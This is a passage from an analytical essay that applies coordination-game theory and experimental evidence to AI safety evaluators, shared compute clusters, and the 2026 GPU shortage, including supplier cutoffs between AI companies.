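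Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl television advertising, which Morris and Shin describe, offers some indirect evidence that publicity matters in this way. Advertising during the Super Bowl costs more per viewer than advertising to smaller audiences. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences are those whose products people want more when others buy them, such as computers that need compatible software. Unlike battery sellers, these advertisers have a reason to care whether viewers know what other viewers have seen.

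This suggests that a widely read report of bad news about a shared AI resource can do far more damage than the same facts passed around privately, which matters for any rule that requires evaluators to publish their finances. Publicity also strengthens the effect of good news, so a well-publicised renewal by one developer could reassure the others even if they had all expected it.

### Why private assurances can fall short

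Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein described the electronic mail game, in which two players can come arbitrarily close to common knowledge and still fail to coordinate.

In a version of it with the two developers, their testing service is equally likely to be sound, with the payoffs of 15, −10 and 5 from the original game, or broken, in which case each does best to leave. Only A learns which. If the service is sound, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

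If the service is broken, A leaves. If B hears nothing, B is 99 percent sure that the service is broken, so it leaves too. Now suppose that the service is sound, and A has sent its first message but received no confirmation. Either A's message or B's confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, B leaves, so A is less than 50 percent sure that B will stay. A stays only if it is at least 60 percent sure that B will, so A leaves.

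B then has the same problem one step later. It has received a message and sent a confirmation, but has heard nothing back. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply, and if the confirmation was lost, A leaves. So B leaves as well. The same argument applies to every further message, so the developers abandon a sound service even after exchanging a hundred confirmations.

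This chain of reasoning works only because the belief threshold is above one half. If A needed to be just 40 percent sure that B would stay, a chance of almost 50 percent could be enough, and the argument would fail at its first step. Morris and Shin note that only some equilibria are this sensitive, including risk-dominated ones such as both developers staying.

The same thing happens in the investment game. Suppose both players estimate *θ* at 0.4, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Each is 99 percent sure that *θ* is above 0.2, 99 percent sure that the other is equally sure, and 99 percent sure that the other believes this too. If it were common knowledge that *θ* was above 0.2, both could sensibly invest. But 0.4 is below the cutoff of 0.5, so neither invests.

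Coordination doesn't require complete certainty. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a weaker notion, common *p*-belief, in which everyone is at least *p* sure of something, at least *p* sure that everyone is, and so on without end. In the two-developer game, common *p*-belief that the service is sound is enough to make staying an equilibrium when *p* is 60 percent, even though near-certainty at only the first three levels of belief would not be enough.

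Telling people together has a different practical effect from telling them separately. If an evaluator phones each of its five clients to report that the other four are staying, each client learns this but not what the others have heard. On one call with all five, each would also know that the others had heard it. Morris and Shin observe that in financial markets, briefings by conference call move prices more than private briefings with the same content.

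Members also need to be able to believe what they tell each other. Morris and Shin describe an analysis by Baliga and Morris in which the two investors can announce their private figures to each other before choosing. If neither investor gains from the other's investing while staying out, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and coordinate perfectly. If an investor who stays out gains from the other's investing, each has a reason to exaggerate, and no such equilibrium exists. In the original testing game, a developer that leaves gets 5 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing from falsely promising to stay. It would have a good reason to make that false promise if it could leave and still use results its rival had paid for.

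### One large member

Some members matter more than others. Suppose a member publicly binds itself to stay before the others choose. The remaining members then need fewer partners among themselves, and the calculation for a member at the margin changes:

| What the remaining members have seen | Chance that enough others stay | Service survives from *V* = |
|---|---|---|
| One member leave | 0.25 | 60 |
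| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 37.5 |
| One member commit | 0.5 | 30 |
| Two members commit, or one that pays two fees | 0.67 | 22.5 |
| Three members commit | 1 | 15 |

When *V* is 25, the service survives if a member that pays two of the five fees commits, but not if only one ordinary member does. The large member can also close the service by itself, because the other three fees do not cover the cost. A large developer that helps fund a shared evaluator may therefore have more influence over whether the evaluator survives than its share of the budget suggests.

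The table leaves out what a move reveals about *V*. If the large member has studied the service closely, its decision to stay suggests that the tests are good, which makes the others more willing to stay. If it knows no more than they do, its decision affects the others only through its fees.

Information also matters when the large member's move is not a public commitment. Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin added one large speculator to the many small ones in the currency model. Morris and Shin report that as the private errors become tiny, the outcome depends on how well informed the large speculator is compared with the small ones, not on its size alone.

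### Doubts about the theory

The currency result also bears on a wider objection that the outcome can depend on details nobody could observe. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single equilibrium remains in games with any number of players and choices as the errors vanish, though which one remains may depend on the exact pattern of the errors. The five-developer game avoids this problem because it has two choices and identical members, and in such games the selected outcome is the same whatever the pattern. Real developers differ in size and in how much they rely on outside tests, so the outcome in a model of them might depend on the pattern.

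In the basic model, each player receives a private figure before anyone acts. In practice, players also learn from what others do, since everyone can see a rival leave or the rental price of chips fall. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, accept that games with this kind of information often have several equilibria. They show that some useful predictions hold in all of them, and that a model in which everyone knows the state exactly would not produce those predictions, though they do not include whether a particular service will survive.

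Few procurement managers follow a chain of reasoning through dozens of steps, but Morris and Shin argue that they don't need to, because a simple rule leads to the same choice: estimate how good the situation is, treat every possible number of other stayers as equally likely, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Laboratory experiments can test how closely people follow this rule. Morris and Shin concede a deeper problem. Their models no longer assume that everyone knows the state of the world, but they still assume that everyone knows how errors in estimating it arise, which is hardly more realistic.

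Finally, the players in these models interact only once. Morris and Shin treat their result as a benchmark and expect repeated dealings and institutions to let people do better. AI developers repeatedly renew contracts with the same evaluators and cloud providers, and there are few enough of them to meet as a group. A service worth 25 to each of five such members might well survive, even though the model predicts its collapse.

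## What experiments with people and AI agents show about runs

Experimenters in a laboratory set the payoffs, so they know whether a shared resource was worth keeping. They can also change what players know about each other while holding everything else constant, which no study of a real bank can do. However, the players are usually students or online volunteers, and more recently computer programs, none of whom face the situation a company faces.

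### Coordination games with people

In a minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort level, and their earnings rise with the lowest effort in the group and fall with their own effort. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players earn the most when everyone chooses the highest. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had students play this game repeatedly. Large groups fell to the lowest effort within a few rounds, while most pairs who stayed together reached the highest. A single cautious member can lower the whole group's effort, and a large group is more likely to have one.

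The minimum-effort game is a harsh case because it requires every member to cooperate. Jasmina Arifovic, Janet Hua Jiang and Yiping Xu (2013) varied this requirement in a bank-run game by changing the share of depositors who had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. Runs were rare when the required share was low and common when it was high. At intermediate shares, some groups ran and others with identical payoffs did not. This fits the five-developer calculations, in which a service survives more easily if it can keep working with fewer members.

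Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) tested the theory of global games in an experiment where participants chose whether to join a currency attack, which paid only if enough of them joined. Most participants attacked on one side of a cutoff and held back on the other, as the theory predicts. But they took the risk of attacking more readily than it predicts, and so did better as a group. If developers behaved the same way, they would keep some services that the model predicts they would abandon.

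A group that has failed to coordinate can recover. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) first let groups settle on low effort and then raised the bonus for coordinating. Effort rose, and a large increase worked no better than a small one. Groups that had recovered mostly kept up their effort after the bonus fell again. So a temporary subsidy might be enough to revive a neglected safety tool. However, the laboratory groups were still together when the bonus rose, while an evaluator's former staff may have taken other jobs.

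### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is about rivalry rather than a shared resource. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy. The instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round they also earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and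 tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices could hurt only a player who won or tied the race. That player's chance of losing all their earnings from the race was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. At 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

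Participants chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher maximum. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how safely they played, but participants' choices among six lotteries, made before the race, did not predict their behaviour in it.

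If players must be always safe or always unsafe, both treatments behind the first result fall in the range with two equilibria, from about 0.515 to 0.921, but their belief thresholds are far apart. The figures below follow from the experiment's payoffs for a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Belief threshold for being safe |
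|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 0.03 |

At 60 percent, a player needs to be fairly confident that the rival will be safe, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance of this is enough. Participants were unsafe equally often at both levels, so the belief threshold explains little about how they played.

One possible reason is that the players did not have to commit to one policy. Once players can react to each other, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. A rival can play unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that unsafe round carries a 10 percent risk and raises the rival's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

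Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy. This is partly because a copier who meets an unsafe rival stays half a step behind to the end, and in this game that means it can't suffer the setback. A real developer in second place can still have an accident of its own, and some disasters would hurt both companies.

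The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results. Participants in it were unsafe 64 percent of the time. This rate was significantly higher than in the other two treatments in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for participants' backgrounds. The treatments also ran at different times, and the mix of participants differed. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

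The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. In one of their simpler models, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Participants who were behind also tended to be less safe, but this result is weaker than the title suggests and appears mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round. In that case, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis and by a fifth in another, though the second estimate is statistically uncertain. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates instead show leaders as slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

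Players in this game also fall behind only when their rival has made more unsafe choices than they have, so the experiment can't easily separate fear of losing from imitation or retaliation. Even the link with the opponent's last move is uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the link is less than half as strong and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

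The data best support the finding that participants tended to behave unsafely when the other member of their pair did. A developer might likewise drop a joint safety test after a rival drops it. But the participants had no joint service to abandon, and in any single round both earned more if both were unsafe than if both were safe. This gave them a stronger temptation to be unsafe than developers have to leave in the testing game, where both do best by staying.

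### How panic spreads, and what calms it

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated three banks with 50 depositors each. They modelled two on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, American banks that failed in 2023, and the third on a safer regional bank. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the depositors. In each round, a depositor saw the bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals, whether its own money was insured, and posts by its neighbours on a social network. It then chose to withdraw or stay, and could write a post. Rajan and Ruaño used Twitter activity from the 2023 crisis to guide the network's structure.

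Rajan and Ruaño tested whether the model behaved like a person by giving it the choices from an earlier laboratory experiment. People in that experiment picked either a fragile bank with a high return or a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. Like the people, the model moved toward the safer bank as the fragile one became more vulnerable. Its answers varied less than theirs, and showing it examples of how to respond made it match them less closely.

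The most useful result concerns how trouble at Silicon Valley Bank reached First Republic. The simulation had three channels: depositors with accounts at both banks, social networks within each bank, and news about one bank that raised worries about the other. Switching them on separately and together, with 20 runs for each combination, gave these failure rates for First Republic:

| Channels switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
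|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News only | 5% |
| Social networks only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
| Shared depositors and social networks | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

With 20 trials, a single failure is 5 percent, so the small figures are imprecise. The jump from 20 to 65 percent is harder to attribute to chance. Shared depositors spread the alarm from one bank to the other, and it then spread through the network among people who had no account at the first bank.

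Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at a news spillover rate of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives and above which it usually fails. Their figures fit this poorly. At a rate of 0.15, the bank failed in 35 to 55 percent of simulations. With shared depositors and networks switched on, it failed in 65 percent of simulations even with no spillover.

In the simulation, as in the real crisis, Silicon Valley Bank failed first, First Republic failed second and the regional bank survived. This is weak confirmation because the researchers scripted part of the stress on the first two banks and gave the three banks different breaking points. They also wrote the rule by which withdrawals raise a bank's apparent risk of default, which built in some contagion. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced the same overall pattern. The results therefore reflect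 the network and the rules more than how language models behave in a panic.

The detailed results for language-model depositors come from one run of the simulation, in which 81 percent of uninsured depositors and 35 percent of insured ones withdrew. Both rates are higher than the 30 percent withdrawn from Silicon Valley Bank, possibly because the simulation limits how many withdrawals a bank can process in a round.

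If the simulation applies to AI, two evaluators with separate staff and sound finances could still get into trouble together when they depend on the same few developers. A social network like the simulated one matters less when there are only five clients who can all talk to each other directly.

Messages might stop a panic as well as spread one. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a study accepted by *Management Science*, tested what a bank could say to frightened depositors. The participants, 1,200 Americans surveyed in March 2025, read about a run on a local bank that was not their own, then a viral post urging everyone to withdraw. They imagined holding uninsured deposits and said whether they would take their money out.

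The respondents fell at random into eight groups. According to the *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”*, one group read nothing more and another read an irrelevant weather headline. A third learned that a friend had withdrawn money from the respondent's own bank. The rest read one of five other messages:

- an email in which the bank described its finances as strong and its audits as rigorous
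- a short text from the respondent's personal contact at the bank
- a headline in which the president called the banks stable
- a similar headline about the head of the Federal Reserve
- a post about the damage that bank runs did in the Great Depression

The study also put the questions to a language model that played depositors of different ages, incomes and levels of education. After checking the model's answers against those of the human respondents, the author used it to test many more versions of the messages. The number of people who meant to withdraw fell substantially when the bank sent direct, personal messages that strongly reassured them and said explicitly that it would survive.

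Reassurance can also backfire. Some respondents took an official statement as a sign that something was wrong, or said they did not trust the bank or the government to tell the truth. One described the logic of a self-fulfilling run, reasoning that rumours come true when enough people panic.

None of the messages in the human survey said that other depositors were staying. They were about whether the bank was sound, and only the remark about the friend mentioned what anyone else had done. So the survey shows that reassurance about the bank's soundness can help, but it doesn't test a credible assurance that others will stay, which is what would identify a self-fulfilling withdrawal. An experiment for AI evaluators could compare the two kinds of reassurance by telling some clients that the accounts are in order and others that the remaining clients have renewed.

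The answers also described what respondents intended to do with imaginary money. To project how a run would unfold, the author fed these answers into a simulated network of 600 people with about eight neighbours each. The simulation assumed that people become more inclined to withdraw as more of their neighbours do, so the projections aren't evidence that panic spreads this way.

### AI agents as investors

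The studies of depositors used language models as stand-ins for people. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, examines the AI agents themselves, because investors have begun to let such agents make decisions for them.

The paper's game is close to the Diamond–Dybvig bank. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem. An investor who redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay that 1, so each redemption leaves less for those who stay. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays gets

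2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where *θ* measures economic conditions. Redeeming is always better when *θ* is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between these values, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria. At a *θ* of 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems and less than 1 if more than 20 others do.

The first group of agents used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each agent kept one score for redeeming and one for staying under each set of conditions. It usually took the action with the higher score and occasionally tried one at random. After each round, it moved the score of the action it took a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. It had no information about the rules of the game or the other investors. The agents played 500,000 rounds and tried random actions less often over time.

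When returns were steady, these agents coordinated perfectly. They all redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who thought each of the others was equally likely to redeem or stay would use the same cutoff. The global-games rule, which treats every possible number of redemptions as equally likely, gives a cutoff of about 0.57. The agents came close to that cutoff without doing any of the reasoning behind it.

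Anand and colleagues then made returns risky by having the fund's investments pay 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. In theory, this should not affect investors who care only about average returns. But the Q-learning agents now redeemed far too often, and mostly stopped only when *θ* reached about 0.85, well inside the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

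At a *θ* of 0.8, the average payoff from staying is 1.6 if everyone stays. It takes five failures in a row to lower an agent's score for staying from 1.6 to below 1, the payoff from redeeming. The chance of that is about one in 3,000, but the agent meets the same conditions thousands of times. Once its score drops below 1, the agent redeems, and so rarely gets the good results that would correct the score. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. The agent's departure also lowers the payoff for those who stay.

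This is a mass withdrawal from a sound fund, but it is not self-fulfilling by the three tests. The agents leave because of their own bad experiences, so a promise that the others will stay would not persuade them to stay. Reducing their losses helps more. When the researchers had the fund pay 0.75 instead of nothing after a failure, and cut its payout after a success to keep the average the same, the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2.

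The second group of agents used DeepSeek's R1, a language model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thirty separate copies received the same description of the game, with the randomness setting at zero. Risky returns hardly affected their choices, because they compared average payoffs. They also chose correctly whenever one action was better regardless of what the others did.

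Between those extremes, the copies disagreed. Some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would settle on the best outcome. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to play safe, thought redeeming and staying equally likely, or wanted to guard against the worst case. They could all calculate how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, but they had no common way to predict how many there would be. The result was a partial withdrawal, which is not an equilibrium of the game and, in the five-developer example, is also the most wasteful outcome.

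The disagreement disappeared when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ* and a description of how the errors arose. In one trial, all 30 copies reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates differed. This is how players in a global game should behave, but some copies identified the problem as a global game by name, so they may have recognised an exercise from the economics literature. The copies were also told how everyone's errors were distributed, which is seldom known when a contract is up for renewal.

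The wording also affected the copies' choices. More stayed when the researchers removed all mention of funds and money but kept the payoffs the same. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. Their account of what the copies believed depends on a second language model that sorted the copies' written reasoning into categories, and that reasoning may not be what produced their choices.

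These results are evidence about developers only by analogy, because developers do not decide whether to fund an evaluator through half a million rounds of trial and error or by asking 30 copies of a chatbot. The results bear more directly on software that buys and releases computing capacity for a company. Suppose several developers share a cluster, and each has an agent that decides every hour whether to keep its share or rent elsewhere. If the agents learn by trial and error, a few outages could drive them away from a cluster that is cheaper and better on average. A partial credit after each outage might keep them there, even if the cluster charged more at other times to pay for it.

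If the agents are language models, the risk is that they would disagree about whether the others will stay, even when every developer uses the same model and instructions. The experiment suggests developers could reduce this risk by giving the agents a shared rule for predicting one another. A real market might contain both kinds of agent and different language models. Anand and colleagues did not test such mixtures and leave them to future research.

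## Why holders of computing capacity hoard it or cut others off

A company that stays in a shared resource can still damage it by hoarding, which means keeping computing capacity it doesn't need now for fear of not getting it back later. Other companies can't rent that capacity, and they have more reason to hold on to their own.

### How hoarding feeds on itself

Suppose five firms each rent one cluster of chips from the same provider. None needs its cluster this month, but each will need one next month. A firm can keep its cluster and pay a month's rent of 2, or hand it back and look for another next month. A firm that looks and finds nothing loses 9 because its work has to wait. One new firm will also be looking next month, and the provider assigns free clusters at random.

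If *m* firms hand back their clusters, *m* + 1 firms will compete for *m* clusters, so each has an *m*/(*m* + 1) chance of getting one. The last column shows how much better or worse off a firm is, on average, than if it had kept its cluster. The numbers are again invented.

| Other firms that hand theirs back | Chance of getting a cluster next month | Average gain from handing back |
|---|---|---|
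| 0 | 1/2 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 0.5 |

A firm does best to hand its cluster back if at least three of the other four do, and to keep it otherwise. So there are two equilibria, one where all five firms hand their clusters back and one where all five keep them, and every firm is better off in the first. If they all keep their clusters, the clusters stand idle for a month and the new firm finds nothing to rent, which makes the fear of a shortage look justified. Under the global-games rule, which treats every possible number of other firms handing back, from zero to four, as equally likely, handing back has an average payoff of −0.61, so the firms hoard.

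Firms that fear a shortage also sign longer leases, which can reduce how much capacity comes onto the market even when no chips sit idle. If leases end at evenly spaced dates, about 8 percent of rented capacity comes up for renewal each month with one-year leases, but under 3 percent with three-year leases. A firm that needs capacity at short notice then finds less of it at a higher price, concludes that the shortage is getting worse, and signs a long lease too.

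As in a bank run, fear can cause the outcome everyone feared. But hoarding pushes rents up, which makes an idle cluster more expensive to keep, whereas Diamond's bank promises each early withdrawer $1.28 no matter how many there are. If this month's rent in the example rose from 2 to more than 4.5, each firm would hand its cluster back even if it expected no other firm to.

This restraint applies only to firms that face the higher rent. Customers who rent on demand, by the hour and without a fixed term, often don't. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only occasionally, so in a shortage the capacity sells out before the price rises much.

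Hoarding is also easier to reverse than a run on an evaluator, because the chips still exist and their holders can release them as soon as they stop expecting a shortage. A guaranteed right to get capacity back would remove the motive for keeping it. Public reserves of capacity and rules for pooled clusters are partly meant to remove that motive.

### The shortage of 2026

On-demand computing capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and customers who held some would not release it even after prices rose, SemiAnalysis reports. The rent for an H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that many AI companies still use, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 on a one-year contract. About half the providers the firm asked for 64 older chips had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

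Some tenants renewed H100 leases at the hourly rate agreed two or three years earlier, although chips normally lose value as newer ones appear. AI labs were also renewing leases on their older clusters instead of letting them return to the market.

SemiAnalysis helps broker such rentals and sells price data, so it benefits when customers worry about supply. But other sources describe the same shortage. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that renting one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers that could previously sign for one year.

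The contract lengths customers choose are better evidence of hoarding than CoreWeave's minimum term, because a provider in a strong position can demand a long contract from a customer who doesn't want one. Karan Kirpalani of Neysa, an Indian cloud company, said in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* that about two years ago most of his clients wanted contracts of six to twelve months. He said customers now sign for at least three years to protect themselves against rising prices and shortages, and some order chips in advance. Kirpalani sells these contracts, but the motive he describes is the one that drives the hoarding loop.

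Reports from China are mixed. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*, a market review, describes a shift from signing long contracts to fix the price toward signing them to secure capacity. But SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a five-year offer of 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip server, less than the 87,000 for a one-year offer. Tenants who badly wanted secure capacity might be expected to pay more for the longer contract. The lower price doesn't rule out fear of losing access, though, because providers also want long contracts, which they can borrow against on good terms, and may accept less rent to get them.

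A tenant may also keep idle chips because leasing again later would cost more. For example, a tenant that leased H100s for a year at $1.70 in October could cancel in March, with seven months left, but would pay $2.35 if it came back later. Keeping the old lease is cheaper if the chips will be idle for less than about 1.9 months, even if the tenant is certain it could find replacements.

### Fear or plain demand

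Demand grew fast enough to explain most of the shortage without any hoarding. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to The Decoder. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface processed 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute in October and 15 billion by the end of March.

Supply could not respond as quickly. SemiAnalysis describes a steep rise in memory prices, after which server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected returns had fallen. The head of the cloud company Vultr, cited by The Decoder, said buyers had already claimed all the electrical power available through 2026.

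The large labs also behaved like companies that had run out of capacity. Anthropic's API was down for about 23 hours in the 90 days to 8 April (98.95 percent uptime), and some business customers switched to other providers. OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for other products. A company with a large idle reserve would presumably have used that first.

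The case for hoarding doesn't include how much of the capacity that customers refused to release was idle. That figure is crucial because customers who keep chips they are using aren't hoarding them. SemiAnalysis also heard of tenants who sublet parts of their clusters, which is the opposite of hoarding.

On this evidence, real scarcity caused the shortage, and fear probably made it somewhat worse. By the three tests, the shortage was not a coordination failure. Releasing every idle chip would probably not have met demand at the old prices, and nobody has shown that tenants kept their chips mainly because they expected others to do the same.

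### What happened when prices fell

The market stayed tight into the autumn. Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20 percent in mid-2026, according to the newsletter ARPU. By late October, rents had risen 160 percent since January for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to data from the price tracker Ornn, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

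These percentages depend on what the trackers measure. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 rental price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

Several prices then fell in November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports one price index. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarises an investigation by the tech publication The Information, and Sen reports SpaceX's new asking prices.

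| What was for rent | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| B300 chips, price index | $7.72 an hour at the end of October, then $7.19 in November | The Business Times |
| B200 chips, on demand | Down 8.8% between 8 and 24 November | NOWnews |
| Two Blackwell chips, leases of three to five years | Up to 20% below the October average, according to one tenant | NOWnews |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, leases of several years | Down 30–40% in a few weeks, according to one unnamed executive | NOWnews |
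| SpaceX's smaller Blackwell clusters | About $15–15.50 an hour, cut to $10–12 | Sen |

The largest falls in the table come from one anonymous account and one company's asking prices. The B300 index fell by only 7 percent and was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier.

Part of the cause was legal. The United States required permission to ship advanced chips to four countries in South-East Asia and announced a wider crackdown on data centres that rent such chips to Chinese firms. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants then offered their capacity to American firms.

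Some of the surplus came from AI startups that had committed to more servers than they needed, brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). NOWnews reported that at an event for trading chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

Hoarding would be expected to leave such a surplus, but so would companies' honest overestimates of their growth. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* relays a broker's remark that fits neither explanation especially well. He had always expected companies to rent out their clusters between training runs, so some of the capacity on offer may be part of a normal cycle.

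The same article relays TechCrunch's observation, from early December, that the main price indices had stayed fairly stable. If so, the problem may be who holds the capacity, not how much of it the industry needs. Hoarding would cause that problem, but so would chips in different places being poor substitutes for one another. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports Musk's claim that rents were rising for large, complete clusters suited to training and falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips. Musk may be biased because he has capacity to rent out, but CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research also did not see SpaceX's price cut as a sign of collapse. They thought SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid.

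In theory, a release of hoarded capacity can look more like a bank run than the hoarding did. Once holders expect rents to fall, each has a reason to sublet before the others do, because the first to offer spare capacity gets the best price. But lower rents also attract new tenants, which limits the fall. NOWnews reports that prices recovered slightly in late November, so the sell-off had not become a panic.

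### When a supplier refuses a rival

Some companies lose capacity because a supplier won't sell it to them. In March 2026 Meta asked Google for more capacity to run Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google refused and limited Meta's use of the models, according to The Indian Express (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Several other Google customers were also affected, though Meta was hit hardest. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) notes that neither company would comment.

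Scarcity is the most likely explanation for Google's limits. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors that a shortage of computing power was slowing the growth of its cloud business, and Google had agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for capacity. Google may have been more willing to ration a competitor, but it also limited other customers, which suggests that rivalry was not the main cause. The case fails the viability test because Google did not have enough capacity to give every customer what it wanted.

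Even so, the refusal gave Meta a reason to depend less on a shared supplier. Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, and it has been moving work to its own model, Muse Spark. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes a similar reaction to the shortage among some startups that lease capacity and resell it. They used to own no chips but have begun to buy them because rented capacity is harder to find.

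Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf in 2025 is harder to classify. Windsurf makes an AI coding tool, and news reports said that OpenAI was about to buy it. In June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive at the time. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

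OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the startup Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained its access to Claude. Anthropic probably didn't solve its capacity problem in those few weeks, so the change of prospective owner explains the reversal better than scarcity does.

Kaplan's second reason resembles the motive for a run, since Anthropic pulled back from a customer it expected to lose. But the withdrawal was not self-fulfilling, because OpenAI never bought Windsurf. The case probably also fails the assurance test, because even if Windsurf had promised to keep buying Claude for years, Anthropic would still have been selling to a company that its main rival was about to own. Cognition's purchase of Windsurf kept that rival from owning it and also made a lasting relationship more likely, so Anthropic's reversal can't fully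 separate the two motives.

OpenAI was later the supplier in a similar deal. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, another coding tool, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. The change of owner prompted the decision, and an assurance that Cursor would remain a customer would not have reversed that change. SpaceX's Grok competes with OpenAI's models, so rivalry is again the obvious explanation.

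Rivals do sometimes supply each other. SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google, although all three sell AI models. One possible reason is that a company gives away little by renting out chips, whereas a developer that sells access to its best model improves a rival's product. Rent is also a large source of income, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

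### Early commitments and the risk of a bust

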